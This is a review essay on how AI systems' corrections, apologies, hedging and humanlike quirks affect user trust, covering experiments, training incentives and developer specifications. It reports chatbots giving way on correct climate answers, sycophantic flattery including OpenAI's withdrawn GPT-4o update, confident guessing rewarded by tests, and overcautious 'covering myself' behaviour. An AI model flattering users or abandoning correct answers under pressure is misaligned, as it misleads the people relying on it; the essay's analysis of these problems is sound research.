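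Bluvstein and colleagues argue that a correction is a sign of an attentive mind, because someone who fixes a slip must be following the conversation and care how they come across. People tend to think machines do neither. They also point out that in most studies where a blunder made someone more appealing, that person acknowledged or corrected it. The contestant in the 1966 coffee experiment, for instance, acknowledged the spill aloud.

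Participants in the second experiment rated the agent more helpful after a corrected typing error (4.59, compared with 4.10), although they had seen only its greeting, which gave no evidence of its accuracy. Bluvstein and colleagues also report that corrected errors fairly consistently made people more willing to take the agent's recommendation. They did not test whether the recommendations were good, so this would be an overall increase in reliance, without making people better at telling right advice from wrong.

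They caution that typing errors are harmless and familiar, and that they suggest a human typist. A language model doesn't type, so a developer who wanted this effect would have to add the errors deliberately, and users who found out might reasonably feel tricked.

### Corrections of false health claims

A factual mistake gives users a better reason to doubt a chatbot. For *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a sociable chatbot that asked about their day and favourite dishes. Drew then made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from a web page or from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

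| Who corrected the claim | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) | Fall in belief in the claim (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by about the same amount, but people thought better of Drew, the chatbot, when it made the correction itself. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damaging the chatbot's credibility. The experiment does not quite show this, because it had no group in which Drew made no mistake, and participants rated Drew only at the end. Drew may have lost some credibility in every group, but less when it corrected itself.

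Part of the difference is reasonable, because a chatbot that catches its own mistake has shown an ability that one corrected by a web page has not. But some participants inferred more than that. One wrote that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", though the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. Correcting an answer doesn't usually change the model behind an ordinary chatbot either, so the chatbot may make the same mistake with the next user.

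Among people Drew corrected, those who had disclosed more about themselves in the friendly conversation beforehand changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). There was no such link when the web page or Dr. Kerry made the correction. This was useful here because the corrections were true, but if a sociable chatbot replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the same rapport might make the new mistake more persuasive.

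Rapport also had a downside when the correction came from someone other than Drew. One participant in the Dr. Kerry group decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

### Does an apology restore trust?

A person who apologises for bad advice often implies that they will take more care next time. The philosophical paper *beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots cannot truly apologise, because they only echo what people say and lack the moral agency that would make an apology matter. Even if that argument is wrong, a chatbot's apology for one answer gives users no reason to expect more care with the next.

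Studies of whether robots' apologies restore trust have had mixed results. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, count three studies in which apologies restored trust, three in which they did not and one in which an apology reduced trust further.

Two experiments published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026 compared apologies from an AI with apologies from a human expert. According to *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, participants estimated people's weight or attractiveness with help from one of these advisers. The adviser gave accurate estimates, then a badly wrong one, and followed it with no apology, a simple apology or an apology that explained the error.

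After an error and an apology, people reduced their reliance on the AI more than on the human expert. The weight of advice, which measures how far people move from their own estimate towards the adviser's, fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the expert. Someone who had been moving 60% of the way towards the advice would then move only 15% of the way for the AI and 26% for the expert. If the adviser was still more accurate than the participants, a fall that large would leave them relying on it too little. However, their stated confidence in the advice did not fall significantly more for the AI.

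A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. Adding an explanation helped restore reliance, but only when people were estimating weight, a task with a right answer.

#### Who should take the blame?

The kind of explanation also made a difference. On the weight task, people returned to the AI's advice more readily when the apology attributed the error to something outside the AI, such as input information that had included no similar images, than when it cited a limitation of the tool, such as not yet supporting certain features in the image. OwnYourAI suggests that people see an AI's ability as fixed, so an admission of weakness sounds permanent.

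An earlier study, *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, suggests the opposite. In its online experiment with 37 people, agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely seemed more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. That study measured impressions and the newer result concerns reliance, so they could both be right. Researchers also classify internal and external causes differently. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* treats blaming inaccurate data as a way for an AI to take responsibility, while the *AI & Society* experiments treated missing data as an external cause. Internal and external causes are hard to separate in a system that learns from data.

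An explanation of an error is more useful to users if it is true and shows where the next error is likely to be. "I had no similar images" could help them rely on the system selectively, by ignoring its estimates for unusual photographs and using the rest. A false explanation would lead them to doubt the wrong answers. According to OwnYourAI's summary, a misleading apology might be acceptable in some settings, such as a navigation aid that needs to keep its users calm. But users who are wrong about why the aid failed may find it harder to notice when it fails again, even if they are calm.

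*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) tested three styles of chatbot apology on 162 participants. They generally preferred an apology that explained the mistake to a routine or an empathic one, although this varied with the context. A notice from TU Dortmund, a German university, describes a 2026 experiment in which 261 people used a conversational AI that appeared to fail. Explanations and humanlike attempts to make amends restored trust about equally, but more people kept using the system after an explanation. Continued use benefits the developer, but whether it benefits users depends on how the system compares with their alternatives.

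### Revisions in displayed reasoning

Models that show their reasoning sometimes visibly correct themselves, for instance by checking a sum, finding it wrong and starting again. Seeing this might reassure users that the model checks its work, or worry them that it made a mistake.

*ReTrace* (2025) tested ways of turning a model's reasoning into diagrams. Some participants became more doubtful after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations, but most of the others said they trusted the answer more because they understood it better. One said that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result". Another had not realised the model was verifying anything until the diagram showed it, so users may overlook revisions in a long block of text.

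The experiment could not show which reaction was more sensible because the questions were easy to check. Under every format, participants correctly judged whether the answer was right in 16 or 17 of 18 cases. A revision would matter more on a question the user couldn't verify.

*Watching AI Think* (2026) suggests that displayed thoughts can also influence people by making a chatbot seem caring or expert. Participants discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed emotionally supportive thoughts, thoughts that stressed expertise, or no thoughts. The display changed how empathetic the chatbot seemed and how much people trusted it. A developer could in principle also show a chatbot reconsidering its answers to make it seem diligent.

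Users' existing opinions limit how carefully they read the AI's reasoning for a correction. In an experiment on moral judgements by Park and colleagues, people's trust depended most on whether they agreed with the AI's verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed, and those who agreed found fewer errors. Someone who hopes ibuprofen is safe may therefore welcome a revision from "unsafe" to "safe" but examine the opposite revision closely.

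A model can also contradict itself without acknowledging it. In a study where people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) identified inconsistency as one of three features likely to affect reliance. One participant who noticed an inconsistency said, "I don't trust it as much." Contradictions are a useful but incomplete warning, since only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers used in the paper's follow-up experiment contained any.

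None of these studies compared the same reasoning with and without a revision, so the effect of the revision itself on reliance remains unknown.

### Giving way to an objection

A chatbot that changes its answer may be replacing a correct one. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on how AI models answer questions about climate science. The models answered about 90% of the questions accurately in English, according to Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026).

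The researchers then objected to answers that 15 models had got right, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and inventing evidence. Every model changed some correct answers, according to a UN News story carried by allAfrica (2026), and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the changes came after the first objection, before the researchers had offered any evidence.

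The 80% figure is a share of the answers that changed, not of all the models' right answers. The test also covered only right answers, so every change was for the worse. A model that never changed its answers would have scored perfectly, but it would be no use to someone who had spotted a real mistake. A fuller test would also include objections to wrong answers and report how often the model changed right and wrong answers separately.

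A chatbot that gives way whenever its user objects can leave the user no more accurate than they would be alone. As a rough calculation, suppose the chatbot in the earlier examples, which gets 80 of 100 questions right, answers yes-or-no questions for someone who would get 60 right alone. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 44 questions, and the chatbot will be right on 32 of those. If the user objects each time and the chatbot always gives way, the user still gets only 60 right. They may also feel surer of their 40 wrong answers, because they seem to have persuaded a knowledgeable adviser.

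New evidence is a better reason to change an answer, but the user has to judge the evidence as well. A chatbot should change its answer about ibuprofen if the packet leaflet contradicts it. The invented evidence in the climate test was not a good reason to change an answer, and a user who half-remembers something from a website may supply bad evidence unintentionally.

### Choosing how a correction sounds

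Designers can choose much of a correction's style, as the system in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows. A tiny model on a smartwatch or smart glasses writes the first four to eight words of a reply almost instantly, and a much larger model on a remote server writes the rest. This hides the larger model's delay, but if the opening is wrong, the user has already seen it, and the larger model has to recover from the error in view of the user.

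With one pairing of models, the larger one corrected 3.7% of four-word openings, 8.4% of eight-word openings and 16.4% of 16-word openings. The researchers gave it three ways to do this:

- **Explicit correction:** a sentence that begins "Correction:", followed by the full answer.
- **Natural recovery:** a short bridging phrase that steers away from the mistake, as a fluent speaker might.
- **Humour-aware recovery:** a joke that treats the wrong opening as a deliberate detour.

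Fifteen people each ranked the three styles on ten questions. They liked natural recovery best, then humour, then explicit correction. Cheng and colleagues conclude that people favour a recovery that feels like part of the reply, but they still consider explicit correction most suitable when the stakes are high.

In this system, users have good reason to prefer the corrected answer, because it comes from a far more capable model. The style of the correction affects whether they notice it. Someone who glances at their watch, reads "Yes, ibuprofen is usually fine with" and looks away will miss any correction that follows, and even someone who reads on may miss a gentle one. Humour makes the mistake look intentional, which removes the sign that the system can be wrong. The study measured only which style people preferred, so it cannot show whether they also came away with the right answer.

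### When to believe the new answer

On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer makes it right and changing a right answer makes it wrong. If *p* is the share of first answers that are right, a changed answer is more likely to be right than wrong only if:

chance of changing a wrong answer / chance of changing a right answer > *p* / (1 − *p*)

For changing its answers to improve its accuracy, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time must be more than four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. The more accurate its first answers are, the higher this ratio must be. The best models in the climate report got up to 96% of textbook-style questions right, which requires a ratio above 24. A chatbot that changes its answer whenever a user objects will fall far short of these ratios unless its users object mainly to its mistakes.

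Suppose the chatbot that gets 80 of 100 questions right rechecks its work and changes half of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones:

| After rechecking | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Unchanged answers | 76 | 10 | 88% |

Rechecking raises the chatbot's total from 80 correct answers to 86. Only 4 of the 14 answers it changed were originally right, so users should prefer the new ones. But they should still trust a changed answer less than an unchanged one, because the chatbot tends to change its answers to questions that are difficult for it. Users who become more confident in a chatbot because it has just corrected itself are therefore making a mistake.

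Users should be more cautious about a chatbot's corrections when a question has many possible answers, because the chatbot can replace one mistake with another. If only 6 of the 10 wrong answers it changed became right, 43% of the changed answers would be right, up from 29% before the changes. A user who gets 60% right alone would do better to work those answers out independently.

Users can't see these rates, but they can often see what prompted the change. Cheng and colleagues cite 2023 research that found language models needed outside feedback to correct themselves. Newer models may need it less, but a chatbot that has consulted the leaflet or rerun a calculation still has better grounds for a new answer than one that has only been asked "Are you sure?" A specific reason, such as a confusion between two named medicines, also gives the user something to check with a pharmacist. If only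 the user's disagreement prompted the change, they could ask again in a new conversation without saying which answer they expect.

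## How training and testing reward confident answers

When Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5, its numerical confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its ordinary wording did not. That result can arise without anyone intending it, because developers compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know" and train them on the choices of people who slightly prefer replies without hedges.

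### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Students who don't know the answer to an exam question usually guess, because a blank earns no marks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models are always in this position. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

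When a test gives no credit for admitting ignorance, guessing someone's birthday scores better on average, even with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Suppose two chatbots each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a one-in-three chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One always guesses, and the other says when it doesn't know.

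| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with 3 points off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Admits ignorance | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

The usual score puts the guesser ahead. But users who get 60% of questions right on their own would be better off with the other chatbot. They could accept its 70 answers and work out the remaining 30 themselves, getting 18 of those right. That would give them 88 correct answers, compared with 80 if they accepted all the guesser's answers.

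Kalai and colleagues also explain why models have gaps in their knowledge that they fill by guessing. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, they predict that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but it would then score lower on most tests.

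"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply containing invented facts.

### Taking points off for wrong answers

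A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. To make answering worthwhile only when a model's confidence is above some threshold *t*, a test can deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The average score from answering is then:

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should answer. One that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 points on average, so it should say "I don't know".

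Some exams for people have penalised wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions, so that a model can guess freely when mistakes carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. They want popular tests to adopt this because they think adding a few specialised tests for invented facts would achieve little.

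As a rough calculation, suppose a developer gives ten tests equal weight and the model treats them all alike. Every test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for no answer, but only one deducts 3 points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − 0.3 × (1 − *p*) points on average, so guessing scores better than not answering whenever *p* is above about 23%. If five of the ten tests had the penalty, the threshold would rise to 60%.

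#### Objections to the proposal

The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect the harm a mistake does in real use, but that this harm varies too much between users and subjects for the approach to be practical. A single penalty also treats all wrong answers alike, whether the model gets a dose slightly wrong or recommends a dangerous drug.

A penalty for wrong answers rewards abstaining but not hedging, which is a bigger limitation for displayed fallibility. A multiple-choice test records only the option the model picked, so "I think it's B" and "It's definitely B" earn the same mark with or without a penalty. Models trained for such a test might say "I don't know" more often but word their remaining answers just as confidently. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models can also signal doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions,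 and that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete.

Accuracy scores are also useful, because a developer may want to know how much a model can get right when it attempts an answer. Reporting the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would preserve that information without anyone having to set a penalty for wrong answers.

The case for the proposal is also mostly theoretical. The paper proves that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong marking and shows that such marking is common. It does not report an experiment in which changing the marking made a developer's models answer "I don't know" more often.

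### How raters' choices become a reward

Test scoring explains why models guess, but training on human preferences has a more direct effect on how their answers sound. This training usually has three steps:

1. People called raters see two replies to the same request and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of reply that raters chose.
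3. The chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The standard formula for turning scores into predicted choices is:

chance that raters prefer reply A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When a reward model gives two replies equal scores, it predicts that raters will split evenly between them. When one reply scores a point higher, it predicts that raters will choose that reply 73% of the time. If raters choose hedged replies slightly less often, for whatever reason, the reward model can learn to give hedged replies lower scores, even if nobody told the raters to think about confidence.

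#### Evidence from the models of 2023

*Relying on the Unreliable* looked for this effect in nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, using 284 multiple-choice questions. When the researchers simply asked the questions, only about 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When they used prompts that asked for an explanation or a statement of how sure the model was, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Nearly half (47%) of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

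Preference training seems to have contributed. Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before that stage expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the versions from after it did the reverse. The researchers then gave a publicly available reward model short replies to questions about capital cities:

| Wording of the reply | Average reward score |
|---|---|
| Plain, such as "It's" | 4.03 |
| Certain, such as "I'm 100% certain it's" | 0.82 |
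| Hedged, such as "I think it's" | −1.86 |

Under the standard formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. Real raters had a much weaker preference. In the datasets behind the reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

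Part of this difference may come from the length of the replies, because a "perhaps" hardly matters in a long answer but matters more in a one-line answer about a capital city, where raters have little besides the wording to judge. But the difference also suggests how a slight preference among raters could become a strong one in the model used to train the chatbot.

The datasets do not prove that raters disliked hedging itself. People tend to hedge when they know less, so the hedged texts may also have been vaguer or less accurate, and raters may have been right to reject them. A reward model that learned this pattern would still be a problem if it penalised warranted hedges.

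Raters also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts that stressed certainty, so their preferences push chatbots towards plain statements. But in the paper's experiment with trivia questions, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that stressed certainty, so a chatbot can sound sure just by leaving out any mention of uncertainty.

Preference training pushes models towards overconfidence, and the same paper found that users recover from this less easily than from excessive doubt. Participants in groups of 25 played 50 rounds of a game in which they decided whether to rely on an AI's answers and then learned the result. In one group, the AI gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds, and participants later made the right decision only 86% of the time when it expressed the right level of confidence. In another group, the AI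 instead hedged on five right answers, and participants later made the right decision 98% of the time.

#### Do newer models still hedge too little?

The models in those tests are three years old. Ibrahim and colleagues, in their paper on over-reliance, write that current models often default to confident, fluent answers and cannot reliably express uncertainty, but the studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024. Tests by Tao and colleagues are better evidence about later models. They suggest that the problem persisted after 2023 but varies between developers, since an instruction to hedge helped Claude Sonnet 4 far more than GPT-5.

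### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Damani and colleagues (2025) on training models to reason about their own uncertainty. One simple way to build such a reward is to have the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer, then subtract the squared error of that confidence from its mark:

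reward = *y* − (*y* − *q*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If its stated confidence is 100%, its average score is 0.40. If its stated confidence is 70%, its average score is 0.49, the highest possible for that answer.

In general, a model that honestly states its confidence, *p*, earns *p*² on average. A guess is therefore still worth making, but it earns the full reward only if the stated confidence is honest. This scoring encourages hedged answers better than a penalty that makes the model withhold its answer. Someone with a headache may prefer "probably safe, but check with a pharmacist" to "I don't know".

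This reward needs questions with known answers, so a developer could use it for trivia or arithmetic but not for career advice. It compares confidence with the truth, so, unlike the faithful-hedging methods, it would penalise a model for confidently repeating the same mistake. The reward also produces a number, which the developer would still have to turn into words that users understand.

### What developers ask their models to do

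In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. The update also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

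In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) said a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. The model should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless asked for them.

The examples show that OpenAI objected to needless doubt as well as false confidence. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, the model breaks the rules by guessing that it is ibuprofen instead of asking for the medicine's name. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the model breaks the rules by replying only that it's hard to say. It should pass on what reports suggest and note that neither company has confirmed it.

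That version also ranked the possible outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Unlike the usual test scores, this ranking puts "I don't know" above a wrong answer. But it doesn't include how much better each outcome is than the next, and how often a model should hedge depends on those differences.

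Suppose a test gives 1 point for a plain right answer, 0.6 for a hedged right answer, 0 for "I don't know", −1 for a hedged wrong answer and −3 for a plain wrong answer. A model would then do best to answer plainly when its confidence is above about 83%, hedge when it is between about 63% and 83%, and otherwise say "I don't know". But if a hedged right answer scored only slightly more than "I don't know", and a hedged wrong answer only slightly more than a plain wrong one, hedging would never be the best choice, even though the five outcomes would be ranked in the same order.

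In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's aims for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to be "calibrated", which includes acknowledging uncertainty when relevant and conveying no more or less confidence than it has. They also criticise "hedge-everything" help and answers that are deliberately vague to avoid controversy.

OpenAI's 2025 rule depends on whether a hedge would change what the user does, so a model could leave out a small doubt about a trivial fact, while Anthropic's standard depends on whether the stated confidence matches the model's own, whatever the user does next. Askell and colleagues also treat honesty as close to an absolute rule, but OpenAI made its section on uncertainty a default that a conversation's context could override. A user who asked for short, decisive answers might therefore get fewer hedges under OpenAI's rule.

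Anthropic's document also comes close to describing appropriate reliance. It says that depending on an AI for information can be healthy, as long as people's trust responds to whether the AI deserves it.

### Do models follow these rules?

Both companies admit that their models do not fully follow these documents. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely OpenAI's models followed its Model Spec, using 596 prompts that covered 225 specific points. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies.

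| Model | Replies that followed the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models generally did better than GPT-4o, and Guo and Wolfe report improvement on honesty and transparency. Some of this was expected, because OpenAI had changed the rules since it trained the older models. The figures are averages over everything in the document, from tone to dangerous requests, with no separate score for expressing uncertainty. The test used fewer than three prompts per point, too few to measure any single rule about hedging precisely. GPT-5 Thinking, which got the highest score, also graded its own replies.

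A claim that a model is more factual doesn't show that it has become more likely to admit doubt. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality among the models' strengths. But a model can become more factual by learning more, by searching the web or by declining questions it would have got wrong, and only the last of these shows users that it is fallible. To show whether a model has become more likely to admit doubt, a developer would have to report how often it abstains or hedges, and how often it is wrong when it does neither.

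### Which pressure is stronger?

A written rule affects a model only if the developer trains and tests the model on it. The rule may have little effect if the developer rewards calibrated wording in one part of training but uses accuracy tests and raters' preferences everywhere else. Right-or-wrong tests don't reward hedging, and the evidence from 2023 suggests that raters' choices penalize it. On balance, training and testing probably still encourage models to sound sure on questions of fact, though the improvement in OpenAI's results suggests that written rules can partly counteract this.

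Developers also face pressure toward caution, because they may be blamed for harmful advice. Askell and colleagues warn that a model trained always to recommend professional help could learn to care more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. This caution depends on the subject of a question, not on how likely the answer is to be wrong. A chatbot trained under both pressures might remind users to see a doctor in every answer about medicines, yet state a guess about ibuprofen as confidently as something it knows.

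## Do developers gain by making AI seem likeably imperfect?

Training may push chatbots to sound sure of themselves, but some companies deliberately make their products say "um". Developers might therefore profit from AI that seems endearingly flawed. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Small flaws make an AI system seem more likeable or more human.
2. People use a system more, or pay more for it, when it seems likeable or human.
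3. The developer gains more this way than it loses by seeming unreliable.
4. Developers know this, and they add or keep flaws because of it.

The strength of the argument depends on the kind of flaw. A surface quirk, such as an "um", a joke or a typing slip, is unrelated to whether an answer is right. An admission of uncertainty warns the user that the answer may be wrong, and a task error is a wrong answer. Companies openly add surface quirks to voice products, and some users like them. The argument is much weaker for admissions of uncertainty and weakest for task errors.

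### "Um" as a product feature

In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. In one recording quoted by Quartz, it told a salon, "Umm, I'm looking for something around May 3rd." Leviathan and Matias (2018), two of Google's engineers, explained in *Google Duplex* that the hesitations covered the joins between very different pieces of synthetic speech and filled pauses while the system was still working. Google also found in user studies that the hesitations made conversations sound more familiar and natural.

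Some of Duplex's hesitation was an accurate sign that it was less reliable at that moment. When it had to reply within a tenth of a second, it used faster, less reliable methods and usually sounded more hesitant.

Google also had a practical reason to make Duplex sound human. Scott Huffman, the executive who presented it, told reporters that people had hung up on an early version, and that more calls succeeded each time the team made it sound more natural. He hoped the "um"s would help, according to Popular Science's *This is what it's like to speak with Google's reservation-making AI service*, but denied that Google was trying to impersonate people. The team was also improving other parts of the system, so these results don't show how much the "um"s contributed.

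Google's NotebookLM, which turns a user's documents into a podcast with two AI hosts, is a clearer case. Steven Johnson, who works on it, said in an interview quoted in Willison (2024), *NotebookLM's automatically generated podcasts are surprisingly effective*, that the system drafts, criticises and revises a script, and only then adds banter and pauses, because "you cannot listen to two robots talking to each other". A podcast is a finished recording, so these pauses can't be there to hide a delay.

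The podcasts were very popular. Scientific American's *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?* quotes Johnson as saying that after the launch in September 2024 "it just kind of went insane". But Google included the hesitations from the start, so the podcasts' popularity doesn't show how listeners would have responded to a smoother version.

Sesame, a start-up, sells a voice companion that behaves similarly. BroBible's *New AI Voice Is So Realistic People Can't Tell It Apart* quotes an Ars Technica reporter who heard it stumble over words and correct itself, and who called these imperfections intentional. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I tried the most realistic AI voice companion ever created* likewise thought Sesame had designed it to fail the way a person does.

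Smaller developers can buy these speech quirks ready-made. Vapi, which sells software for building voice agents, runs a separate model that inserts "um", "like" and "so" into an agent's replies, a feature its *Orchestration Models* calls "filler injection". LiveKit, another supplier, advises developers in *Prompting voice agents to sound more realistic* to follow each "um" with a 300-millisecond pause and then "so", because an agent that says "um" and continues at full speed sounds fake.

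Not every customer wants an AI voice that hesitates. In *the AI agent keeps saying um etc*, a thread on Vapi's support forum, Malak complained that an agent still said "um" with the feature turned off. Developers of the largest chatbots have also been slower to add hesitations. The reviewer in PCWorld's *Sesame's AI voice app is the best I've tested* (2026) complained in June that ChatGPT and Gemini still spoke their answers fully formed. If hesitations were a sure way to win users, OpenAI and Google would probably have copied Sesame by then.

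### Do people like these quirks?

Zhou and Hu (2024) tested written hesitation in *Beyond Words*. Participants used three chatbots built on the same model. The first typed its answers quickly and smoothly, the second paused as it typed, and the third paused and went back to edit its words. Participants liked the third most and the second least, calling the second "dumb" and "robotic".

Participants took the editing as a sign that the chatbot was intelligent and could correct errors, but none of the edits fixed a mistake. The software replaced randomly chosen words with synonyms, or typed a redundant word and then deleted it. The study was small and preliminary, but it suggests that a developer can get credit for self-correction without the chatbot checking anything.

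The results for speech are less encouraging for developers who want their AI to seem human. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 56 people who played a naming game with a voice agent. The agent said "uh" and "um" to some of them and spoke fluently to the rest. The hesitant agent seemed no more human than the fluent one, but ratings of its competence stayed about the same over the course of the game, while the fluent agent's fell.

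That benefit differs from the one in the argument's opening premise. It is also odd, because participants never learned whether they had picked the right objects, so they had little evidence of how competent either agent was. A smooth voice may have led people to expect more than the agent could offer, since it only named pictures.

Hesitation also changes how sure a system sounds. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) reviews experiments in which listeners thought synthetic speech sounded less confident when it contained fillers, especially in the middle of a sentence. A developer who adds an "um" for charm can therefore make a correct answer sound doubtful. Someone who hears "ibuprofen is, um, fine with those tablets" may reject the answer. If they learn to ignore the "um", they may also ignore hesitations that do reflect lower reliability, such as those that accompanied Duplex's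 less reliable methods.

The evidence on typing errors is similar. Earlier experiments found that a corrected typing error made a customer service agent seem more human. Bluvstein and colleagues also measured how helpful people expected the agent to be. When 301 people looked at a screenshot of a greeting, a corrected error raised expected helpfulness from 4.02 to 5.12 out of 7. When 385 people held a live conversation, the increase was only from 4.70 to 4.91, which could easily be chance. The researchers suspect the increase was smaller because the agent in the live chat asked questions and had no problem to solve. The error may also matter most when people have nothing else to judge the agent by.

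Developers may not expect any benefit. In a pilot study by the same researchers, 403 people predicted that customers would be less interested in dealing with an agent who made and corrected typing errors than with one who made none (3.80 versus 5.76). Only 18% could think of a situation where a typing error might help. If managers share this view, few of them will ask for typing errors, even if the errors would help.

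### Does it bring people back?

The best experiment on what makes people return to a chatbot is about flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 2,405 participants consider disputes with other people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 of them discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

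People who got the flattering chatbot rated its replies more highly and trusted it more than people who got a chatbot that disapproved of them. Their average rating of how likely they were to come back with similar questions was also about 13% higher, a difference of 0.6 to 0.8 points on a 7-point scale. Nobody recorded whether participants came back. Some of the difference between the groups may come from people's dislike of being told off. The researchers left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

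In a part of the study that bears more directly on likeable imperfection, Cheng and colleagues varied both the content and the style of replies to 804 participants. Some replies were warm, informal and humanlike, and others were neutral and machinelike. People were more likely to say they would return when the replies agreed with them, but the humanlike style had no significant effect.

Beliefs about the source did matter in the remaining experiment. Everyone read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants rated their likelihood of returning 0.67 points higher. A developer might therefore gain a good deal if users mistook its product for a person, but much less if the product sounded human and everyone knew it was a machine.

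Flattering users is also close to the opposite of showing them that an AI can be wrong. A chatbot that admits it may be wrong gives users a reason to reconsider. In the live experiment, by contrast, people who talked to the flattering chatbot became about 25% more convinced that they were right, and participants often described such chatbots as "objective" or "honest". The study is good evidence that developers have an incentive to please people, but it doesn't support the idea that they have an incentive to look fallible.

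Even a real increase in visits may not raise revenue. A developer that charges per request earns more from heavier use, but one that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the extra computing and gains only if the extra use keeps people from cancelling or leads them to upgrade.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A developer that follows its users' short-term preferences can make its model sycophantic, as OpenAI did in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

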